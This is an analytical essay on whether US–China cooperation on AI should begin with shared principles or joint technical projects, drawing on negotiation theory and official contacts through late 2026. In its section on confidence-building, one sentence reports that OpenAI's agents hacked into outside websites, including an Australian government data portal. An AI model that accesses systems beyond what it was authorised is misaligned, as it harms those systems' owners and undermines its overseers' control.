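# US–China cooperation on AI: principles first or joint technical projects first?

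## What is being put in order, and where do the talks stand?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments held their first official talks on its risks in May 2024. Since then they have agreed on a few broad statements, the best known of which is that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to open a line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has announced a joint technical project, meaning one in which both contribute people, data, methods or access to a shared task, such as testing a model.

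Cooperation is controversial because the two countries compete for the lead in AI, and research that makes models safer can also make a rival's models more capable, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from reaching such chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Yet some of the dangers cross borders regardless of relations between the two governments. A hacking tool, a bioweapon recipe or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) can start in one country and do damage in the other.

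The debate involves an empirical claim and a recommendation. The claim is that governments agree on principles more easily than on projects, because their interests diverge only over details, namely who does what, by when, and who checks. The recommendation is to hold trust-building forums, which are recurring meetings that make each side's aims and conduct more predictable to the other, before starting technical work such as testing models or sharing information about incidents.

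Either claim can be true while the other is false. Even if Washington and Beijing want the same things in outline and disagree only over details, more meetings won't necessarily settle those details. If a joint test stalls because the engineers would have to show each other things that secrecy rules protect, more talks may not remove the obstacle, but a narrower test might avoid it at once.

The two governments may also differ over principles. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the United States has not endorsed, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. President Trump has since declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Forums might still be the right place to begin, perhaps even more so, because governments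 that disagree widely have more to misunderstand about each other.

The claims also need different evidence. A list of what the two governments have and have not managed to agree on is direct evidence about the claim on principles, but it may not show the reason, since statements could be easy to agree on simply because they commit the governments to little. Testing the advice about forums requires comparing technical work that a forum supported with technical work that had no forum.

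People who favour talking first do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing before a crisis. This is a weaker demand than a habit of talking before any technical work, because officials could form the habit while engineers were already working on a shared task.

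### A scale of commitment

Between a shared sentence and an inspected treaty there are several intermediate steps, listed here roughly by how much each asks of a government.

- Shared statement: both governments endorse an aim and leave open who does what. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Regular forum: officials undertake to keep meeting. The US–China AI dialogue would be one if it continues. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump thinks that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains.
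- Exchange of methods: each side describes how it works without opening its own systems to the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
- Incident notification: each side undertakes to tell the other when something has gone seriously wrong. The incident channel that the two presidents agreed to set up in September 2026 would serve this purpose.
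- Parallel action: each side takes similar steps on its own and reports them, without making them conditional on the other's. An American half of such a pair may exist. Six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. A comparable Chinese programme, separately announced, would complete the pair, but there is no public sign of one framed that way.
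- Joint project: staff from both sides work on one task. Bucknall and colleagues cite the joint research and testing exercise of the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to study the safety of advanced models. Washington and Beijing have announced nothing like it.
- Verified limits: each side accepts a ceiling on what it may build or use and lets the other check. An AI arms control treaty would be an example. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

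The order is debatable in places. A government might find parallel action less awkward than incident notification, because it can choose which of its own measures to publicize, whereas a notification usually admits a failure. The scale is also not a timetable, so it does not rule out starting in the middle. The advice about forums concerns sequencing, which is the order in which governments attempt these steps and what each step must achieve before the next.

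An agreement can also sound as if it belongs at a higher level than it does. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI. This is still a principle-level agreement, a statement of shared aims or norms that leaves open who does what, when and how anyone checks, even though it sounds like a limit on weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have yet to settle which operations count as major military actions.

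Bucknall and colleagues make a simpler distinction. They use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, "collaboration" when parties pursue shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" for both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a common intent on AI without any joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is the American and British testing exercise. They acknowledge that scholars do not agree on how to define these terms.

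Under these definitions, the shared statements between Washington and Beijing are coordination, as parallel action would be, and a joint project is collaboration. Exchanging test methods and notifying each other of incidents fit less neatly, because each side gives the other something but the two need not work on a common task. The two governments now say they are preparing these steps, which is one reason to keep the longer scale as well as the two-way distinction.

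Collaboration is lacking between the two governments, but it is common among researchers. Americans and Chinese collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign partners for American researchers. Most American work on AI safety, however, has no foreign co-author. Companies have also worked across the two countries. Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates founded in China in 1998, developed "deep residual nets" in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the training of large neural networks.

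So the rivalry does not necessarily rule out joint technical work between the two countries. But the record of academic collaboration is a limited guide to what states might do, because a professor may want a foreign colleague's expertise for reasons unrelated to geopolitics and usually has fewer secrets to protect than a ministry.

### Tracks, tests and confidence-building

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track I means talks between officials, and only officials can commit a government. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet outside experts, often in a private capacity, which lets them try out an idea without binding their ministries to it. Track II involves only outside experts, such as academics, company scientists and retired officials. The National Committee on United States–China Relations, the American non-profit behind the interview *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), runs Track II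 dialogues as a standing programme. A trust-building forum can be held on any of these tracks. Advice to begin with forums therefore leaves open whether ministers or scientists should go first, and the two choices differ considerably in what they require and what they can achieve.

Model evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, reliability or the strength of its safeguards. A tester might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, then try to persuade the finished product to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Two governments could cooperate on evaluation to different degrees. Comparing test procedures would be an exchange of methods. Parallel action would mean that each government ran similar tests on its own country's models and reported the results. Only a test that both sides staffed or supplied would be a joint project.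 Bessent's remark about best practices covers only the comparison of procedures.

A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without changing either side's forces or technology. The American and Chinese militaries already use several. Under their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November to review how the two sides had applied agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's Foreign Ministry has also announced a coming memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree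 to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The AI incident channel would be the same kind of measure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The channel might prevent that kind of misreading. This is a practical worry in 2026 because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal.

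### Official contacts to December 2026

| Date | Place | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Forum session, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Lima (Biden–Xi) | Principle-level agreement |
| May 2026 | Beijing (Trump–Xi) | Agreement to open a forum |
| About 19–20 September 2026 | New York | Forum session |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington (Trump–Xi) | Agreement to continue the forum and to set up an incident channel |
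| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen (Trump–Xi) | Principle-level agreement, stated orally |
| 27 November 2026 | Place unknown | Forum session planned, unconfirmed |
| 14–15 December 2026 | Miami (Trump–Xi) | Meeting planned |

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI. It was the first within their trade consultations, but the two governments had held AI talks in Geneva 28 months earlier. Both sides signalled then that they wanted to continue, though the talks did not resume in that form. According to Geopolitechs, after Trump returned to office in 2025 his administration showed little enthusiasm for a separate AI safety dialogue, and the real bargaining was over chips and computing power. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Bessent and Vice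 Premier He Lifeng, who run the trade negotiations, led the New York session, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

The talks were held once in Geneva, lapsed for more than two years and then restarted under different ministries, so they have had little chance to make either side more predictable. The lack of a joint project after Geneva is therefore weak evidence that forums fail to lead to technical work.

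American officials gave mixed signals when the talks resumed. Trump told Fox News after the Beijing summit that he wanted some guardrails on AI, but that it was "a little hard" to call for them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite and spoke of a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Washington and Beijing can share that aim while each still tries to stay ahead of the other. Geopolitechs reproduces both interviews.

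The two governments said in September that the next exchange would take place by November, but it is unclear what would count as an exchange. The Korea Times thought it meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, while others expected a separate session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave the date as 27 November and described preparatory contacts, online and in person, over the agenda, participants and topics. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still carried a note that the dialogue was due that month.

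By 4 December, no public report had confirmed that a separate expert session took place, and UDN is the only source for the 27 November date. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the session, or decided that the conversation in Shenzhen would be enough.

On 10 November Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two countries were establishing. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope and operation unclear. That is less than the September announcements had promised. There is no public sign that the exchange of testing methods has begun, or that anyone has proposed a joint project in the official talks.

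Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the same newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements. Trump and Xi next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The chip dispute is still open, and on 1 December China's commerce ministry again protested against American limits on advanced semiconductors and on remote access to computing power, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

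## Why would broad principles be easier to agree than joint projects?

Suppose two rival governments declare that companies should test dangerous AI models before releasing them, but a year later the governments still have no plan to test a model together. There are at least three possible reasons for this, and each calls for a different remedy.

The two governments may agree to a declaration without noticing that they disagree about which models it covers, because it doesn't require them to specify. When officials later write a test plan, they may find that one side meant models that could help someone make a pathogen, while the other meant models that could stir up political unrest.

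Officials on both sides may instead have known about the difference, been unable to resolve it, and chosen the word "dangerous" because each government could read it in its own way.

Or both governments may have pathogens in mind and want the tests to happen, but each would rather test alone. A joint test would require their scientists to show each other which questions they consider dangerous and how well their safeguards work. Either side could use what it learned to improve its own models and then stop cooperating. Politicians would also have to explain at home why they were helping a rival.

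The claim that US and Chinese interests diverge only in the particulars fits cases where broad principles hide or cover over a disagreement. It doesn't fit cases where a joint project is costly, because the two sides could approve of every detail of the plan and still not want to carry it out. The explanations also lead to different predictions.

| | Hidden disagreement | Covered disagreement | Costly project |
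|---|---|---|---|
| While drafting the declaration | Nobody asks for definitions | One side proposes a definition and the other refuses it | Both sides accept the same definitions |
| Soon after signing | Detailed talks begin, and officials discover the gap | Each government publishes its own reading | Each government takes similar steps at home |
| Where a joint project stalls | Over what the words mean | Often before talks begin | Over access, secrecy and domestic critics |
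| What would help | Comparing definitions early | A change of interests, or a trade on another issue | A project that discloses less |

Outsiders rarely see the drafting, and governments have reasons to hide the cause. An official who does not want to admit a disagreement can cite secrecy rules instead. More than one explanation can also apply to the same project.

Joint projects also usually require governments both to agree on specifics and to give up something valuable, so the two obstacles are easy to confuse. Exchanging the names and telephone numbers of duty officers is highly specific, but each side gives up almost nothing. A promise of "full access" to each other's most advanced models leaves the timing and method open, but each side would give up a great deal. If disagreement over specifics were the only obstacle, governments should find that promise easier to make than the exchange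 of numbers. That seems very unlikely, so what governments must give up probably explains at least part of why principles are easier to agree than joint projects.

### The arithmetic of many details

Joint projects could be harder to agree than principles because they have more details to settle, even if both sides negotiate in good faith. A joint test might have eight: which model, which hazard, whose laboratory, which staff, who sees the raw results, who pays, what the two sides publish, and what happens if the model fails. If each detail had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of falling within a range both sides can accept, and the chances were independent, negotiators would settle all eight only about 17% of the time (0.8 to the power 8). A declaration of principles avoids this problem if it leaves all eight open.

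In practice, the chances of settling each detail are linked, which can raise or lower the odds of settling them all. Suppose relations are good half of the time, when each detail has a 95% chance, and bad the other half, when each has a 65% chance. The average for a single detail is still 80%, but the chance of settling all eight is about 35%, double what it would be if the details were independent. If one question decided everything, such as whether the two leaders wanted the project, the chance would be 80%. The odds can also fall if agreement on one detail makes another harder to settle. For example, a government that has accepted the other side's laboratory may be less willing to accept its staff as well.

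More details can also make agreement possible by allowing trades. Suppose using country A's laboratory would benefit A by three points and harm country B by one, while publishing the results in B's preferred form would benefit B by three points and harm A by one. Either proposal alone would fail because one country would lose, but together they would leave each country two points better off. Negotiators can also drop details. A project with only two open questions would succeed 64% of the time even if the questions were independent.

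The calculation is therefore a reason to keep a first project small, but it is weak evidence that projects must fail. It also gives no reason to prefer one of the three explanations over the others, because any of them could explain why a detail falls outside the acceptable range.

### Settling a formula first

Negotiators can tie details together by agreeing on a formula before discussing them. I. William Zartman and Maureen Berman described this in *The Practical Negotiator* (1982), which divides negotiation into diagnosis, formula and details. The parties first work out what the problem is and whether a settlement is worth seeking. They then look for a formula, and they bargain over how to carry it out only after that. In his essay collection *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2008), Zartman defines a formula as a common definition of the problem and its solution, an identification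 of the terms of trade, a shared sense of a just exchange, or some combination of these.

The usual example is the agreement Egypt and Israel reached at Camp David in 1978. Under its formula of territory for peace, Israel would give back Egyptian land it had occupied in 1967, and Egypt would make full peace. The parties could then judge specific proposals against that exchange. Even so, the American mediators needed twenty-three drafts over thirteen days.

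A formula is more specific than most declarations because it usually contains a bargain. "Territory for peace" specifies what each side gives and gets, whereas "companies should test dangerous models" does not. For a joint test, the formula might be that each government supplies test questions, runs both sets on its own country's models and shares the scores, without giving the other access to those models. Zartman and Berman's work therefore supports starting with something general, but it gives little reason to expect a statement without a bargain to lead to a project.

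Zartman did not think the general stage was easy either. In an essay reprinted in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, he writes that "nailing down general principles is usually a major problem in negotiations". If Washington and Beijing have agreed on principles more easily than that, their principles may not be the kind he meant.

### Wording that each side can read its own way

Parties that can't agree on a bargain can still agree on wording, through what diplomats call constructive ambiguity. They adopt an expression so unclear that both can accept it without giving up their contradictory positions, according to *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, an article from the Center for Israel Education, an American non-profit.

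Leaving an important part of a deal ambiguous may be worthwhile because, as Troitskiy argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough?*, it can help the parties conclude the deal. He takes the Iran nuclear deal and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine as cases. The Minsk agreements also show that ambiguity can help close a negotiation without helping anyone implement the result. They were signed in 2014 and 2015, but the two sides never agreed on the order in which to carry them out, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

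Ambiguous treaties are also common outside security. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, examines the water agreement between Israel and Jordan and notes that many agreements on natural resources are ambiguous. Kassab's *Agree to Disagree?* models environmental agreements among countries whose institutions differ in their capacity to comply. It finds that precise wording attracts more countries for some distributions of capacity, but that agreements need to be vaguer the more governments worry about non-compliance relative to the policy itself. The second finding is probably more useful here, because an agreement between two governments has no wider membership to attract.

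Joint projects leave much less room for ambiguity than broad principles. Two governments can sign a statement about "dangerous models" while meaning different things by it, but engineers running a joint test have to choose a particular model and particular questions. If the vague wording was used to avoid a known disagreement, the work would probably stop at that point. But the governments can stay vague about why they are running the test, and that may sometimes be enough for it to go ahead.

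### Choosing a deal and keeping it

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that governments face two problems in turn when they try to cooperate on almost any issue. They have to choose one agreement from among several that both would prefer to having none, and then stop each other from breaking it. Earlier theorists tended to assume that a given issue presented one problem or the other.

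His model has two states and two possible deals, each better for one of the states. Each state holds out, hoping the other will give in, and both are worse off while they have no agreement. Once one concedes, the deal begins. Either state can then gain by cheating until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

Solving the model means starting from the end. A deal is enforceable if, for each state,

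r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where z is what the state gets each year from the deal, a is what it would get each year by cheating while the other complied, c is its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed, r is the rate at which it discounts the future, and Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond. Some invented numbers give a sense of the scale. Let the deal be worth 0.5 a year, a collapse cost 0.1 a year and the discount rate be 10%. If cheating pays 5 a year, the other side has to catch it within about fifteen months. If cheating pays 20 a year, it has less than four months.

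If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. In that case, Fearon expects discussions about how to make monitoring possible, vague commitments that governments make for other political purposes, or no negotiations. Some of the vague commitments might be "framework agreements" that structure later talks. So one would expect two governments that can't check on each other to make broad statements without agreeing on projects, even if each understands the other's aims perfectly.

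His more surprising result concerns deals that are enforceable. Theorists had generally held that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater then has more future benefits to lose. Fearon accepts this but shows that the same expectation can make states bargain harder over terms. Better terms would pay off for many years, and a state that cares about the distant future loses little by conceding tomorrow instead of today. Where the model produces a delay, the average wait for an agreement is

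(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference between the better and the worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement. In his own example, with a discount rate of 10%, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. Halving the discount rate to 5% would double the average wait from one year to two and lower that figure to about 39%.

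This is a problem for the advice to begin with forums. A standing forum makes future dealings more certain, which should help with enforcement but may also give each side a reason to hold out. A project with an end date should therefore be easier to agree, and states in the model settle faster when the gains are short-lived. Testing one AI model that its developer will replace within months gives the two countries less to dispute than creating a permanent testing body whose rules could favour one of them for decades.

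The effect is not guaranteed. The model allows only two deals. When states can propose any compromise between those two, bargaining theory has no clear answer, and in some versions they agree at once. Fearon claims only that long stalemates will sometimes occur, and he lists other causes of delay, including complex issues, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to build support at home.

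In the basic version of the model, two states can stall even though each knows exactly what the other wants, so a stalemate can be a contest rather than a misunderstanding. In a second version, neither knows how much the other suffers from having no deal, and a state can hold out to prove that it can wait. Reassuring words at a meeting would not prove this, since a state that badly needed a deal could say them too. More information would help, but only if it were hard to fake.

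In many of the case studies that Fearon reviews, governments were stuck bargaining over who should back down and showed little sign of fearing cheating. He warns that this evidence is skewed, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over something they expect to be unenforceable, so researchers who study negotiations mostly see cases in which cheating was a smaller worry. Drezner (2000) reaches the opposite conclusion about multilateral economic sanctions, which he finds fail mainly because firms and governments break ranks once the sanctions are agreed, rather than because of difficulties in bargaining.

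### Agreements that ask for little

Governments can make cheating less of a problem by promising less. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, start from the finding that states usually comply with their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They suspect this is because most treaties are shallow, by which they mean that the treaties require little change from what states would have done without them. They compare such states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

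A trade example shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100% consider reducing them by equal amounts. If each would retaliate for two periods after the other cheats, they can sustain a cut of 5%. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of complying. Even if both threaten to retaliate for ever, they can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures are illustrative and depend on the example's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%.

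There is some evidence for this. Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. They also point to world trade rules, which once let a country that lost a dispute veto the ruling against it. As governments took on more demanding commitments in the 1990s, they removed that veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

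The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticize, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, attribute most violations to unclear treaties, lack of capacity and social or economic change, and would respond with consultation and technical help. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument loses its force if the temptation to cheat is rarer than game theorists assume. They also acknowledge that a few arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without strong enforcement, but they doubt that much can be concluded from these because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time.

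By their measure, a shared principle on AI is shallow if both governments already intended to follow it, however important its subject. A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would be deep only for a government that had planned to do otherwise. But outsiders seldom know what a government would have done without the pledge, particularly in military matters. A shallow pledge may still be useful if it makes each side more confident about the other's plans, but it is poor evidence that the two could carry out a more demanding agreement.

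Joint testing is harder to undo than a tariff cut, which makes it more plausible that countries find principles easier to agree on because principles require them to give up less. A country can restore a tariff if its partner cheats, but it can't take back what a rival has learned about its safeguards. Threatening to end cooperation deters cheating only if the partner values the future benefits more than what it has already learned.

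The most serious form of this worry is a relative-gains problem, which Fearon defines as a state refusing every possible division of the benefits because it fears that its partner will use the gains to threaten or exploit it later. Adjusting the terms doesn't help, since the partner can't credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger. Fearon finds only slim evidence of this problem in trade disputes. It is more plausible for AI, given Bucknall and colleagues' warning that safety research can also improve a rival's models, but it should apply to some kinds of research much more than to others.

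### Agreeing on particulars without principles

So far, the general aims have been easier to agree on. In law, people often find it easier to agree on specific outcomes than on general principles. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes how judges who disagree about liberty, equality or the purpose of punishment can still decide cases together by agreeing on who wins and on a narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. People can support a law to protect endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. They can also accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without having a theory of criminal punishment.

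When an abstraction divides people, they can become more specific. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes this as typical of participants in legal disputes. It also lets them avoid attacking each other's most basic commitments unnecessarily.

Sunstein recognises that people can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators setting up an agency agree that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave the agency to work out what those words require. Sunstein points out that people who were not parties to the agreement then have to do much of the real work. In diplomacy, these would be the officials and engineers who have to turn a leaders' statement into a plan.

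People can also share a mid-level principle but disagree about both the theory behind it and its application. They may accept that a government can restrict speech only when there is a clear and present danger, without agreeing on why, or on whether a particular speech qualifies. In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that people can write a constitution by agreeing on abstract formulas and live under it by agreeing on particular practices.

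Sunstein's examples show that people can settle particular questions without shared principles, but the pressure that makes judges do so is largely missing between Washington and Beijing. A court has to decide the case in front of it and the losing party has to accept the result, whereas the two governments can leave a joint project undecided indefinitely.

Sunstein was writing about law, so sorting AI topics by his scheme takes judgement. Agreement on human control over military AI looks like agreement on an abstraction, because both governments can endorse it while disagreeing about which weapons and decisions it covers. Agreement on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals is closer to the intermediate case. One government may care mainly about attacks from abroad and the other about order at home, and they may disagree about whether the principle restricts open-weight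 models, which anyone can download and modify.

The two countries seem most likely to agree on particulars when the questions are narrow and technical. Engineers could agree on how to record whether a model completed a fixed hacking task, or officials on which facts to report when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. Neither group would have to decide whether the United Nations should govern AI, a principle on which the two governments openly differ. On such topics, the usual advice to start with principles would be backwards, since a general statement would be harder to write than the procedure.

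This works only when the particular question can be separated from the principle. Whether a model completed a hacking task is largely a matter of fact, but the two sides would have to agree on what safety means before they could write a safety test that a model could fail by criticizing a government.

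## Do US–China agreements on AI bear this out?

Washington and Beijing haven't published the drafts of their AI statements, so outsiders can't check who asked for a definition and who refused one. But most of the final texts are public, and so is much of what each government did next. They give some indication of whether the two sides overlooked a disagreement, covered it with vague wording, or agreed on the aim but decided joint work was not worthwhile.

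### Declarations with many signatories

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They resolved to identify risks together and to write their own national policies, "collaborating as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ". They also mentioned tools for safety testing, but did not settle which models to test, which dangers to test for, or who would see the results.

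The words about differing approaches suggest that the drafters knew of disagreements and made room for them. Privacy is a likely example. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the concerns that the signatories acknowledged. But privacy was also the only major risk category on which the paper found weak agreement between American and Chinese domestic documents.

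On the second day of the summit, a smaller group that included the United States, Britain and several of their allies, but not China, backed government testing of advanced models before release. Nobody learned whether Chinese officials would have accepted the same terms. The group seems to have formed around trust rather than a shared definition of safety, which fits the idea that the drawbacks of joint projects are too great.

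The summit did lead to one shared technical document, the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both governments nominated advisers to it. Advising on a review of mostly published work gives away few secrets, so this is weak evidence about joint testing, but it does suggest that how much each side must reveal matters more than how many details they must settle.

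The United Nations General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, and China co-sponsored it. China led the second, in July, with American support.

The March resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI outside the military. It defined that phrase with further adjectives, such as reliable, ethical and inclusive, and each government could decide for itself which systems qualified. The July resolution was about helping poorer countries build and use AI, and it called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Washington was restricting Chinese access to advanced chips at the time and continued afterwards. Both governments must have known they disagreed about this, because Beijing had been protesting against the restrictions for well over a year. The wording allowed Beijing to regard the restrictions as discrimination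 and Washington to regard them as a matter of national security.

In September 2024 the two governments announced separate programmes to help developing countries with AI, within days of each other. A joint programme would not have required either to reveal much about its best models. The more likely obstacle was competition for influence, since working together would have meant sharing the credit. Governments can therefore have reasons to avoid a joint project even when it would reveal few secrets.

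### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower statement, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments published closely matching accounts, but neither defined control or specified where the decision begins. For example, an AI system might classify radar signals as approaching missiles and recommend a response, which a president then orders. A human would have made the decision, but he would have relied on the system's analysis and had only minutes to question it.

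The United States already had a broader rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That seems to cover analyzing the radar data as well as giving the order. In September 2024, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, which contained similar language. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi accepted the Lima wording, which covers only the decision.

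This looks like a disagreement that the two sides knew about and avoided by choosing narrower wording. But the blueprint contained many other provisions, and Beijing may have objected to one of those, or to endorsing a document drafted mostly by American partners.

The Lima statement was shallow for Washington in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, because it called for less than American policy already required. No joint work followed, and there is no public sign that either side proposed any before Biden left office two months later.

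### Two accounts of one summit

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of outcomes. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times quotes its passage on AI. China's list, which the state broadcaster CCTV carried in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points, and the seventh is about AI.

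| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two sides "agreed to establish" an AI dialogue |
| Their purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents |
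| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement mentioned |

The two versions are so similar that officials probably negotiated most of the wording together. They differ slightly on dates, which affects whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen could count as the promised exchange. The US version's "by November" would allow that. The Chinese version says the next dialogue will take place in November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it the "next round", which sounds more like a formal session. If officials held no separate session that month, Beijing would have more reason than Washington to regard the promise as broken.

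The difference over what to call the technology is easier to see. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, "super intelligence", and China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of term and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence".

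If two sides had covered up a disagreement, one would expect each to publish its own reading soon after the agreement. Here the disagreement may be only about a label. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and in that sense an "SI incident" could not yet happen. The American government seems to mean AI in general, but it had no legal definition of the term when it made the agreement. Trump's order renaming the technology, issued a few days later, gave his science adviser 60 days to propose one, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*.

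The more important gap is that neither government has said what would count as an "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed something narrower before the summit, an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither published version includes the national security qualification. Chinese officials may have refused it, or both sides may have dropped it to shorten the text for a list of outcomes. The vague wording hides a known disagreement only in the first case. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other, which is a matter for the channel's operating rules.

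Trump's remarks are more direct evidence about joint projects. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him as writing before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. The day after Xi's visit ended, he told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" because, he said, the United States was ahead by at least a year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

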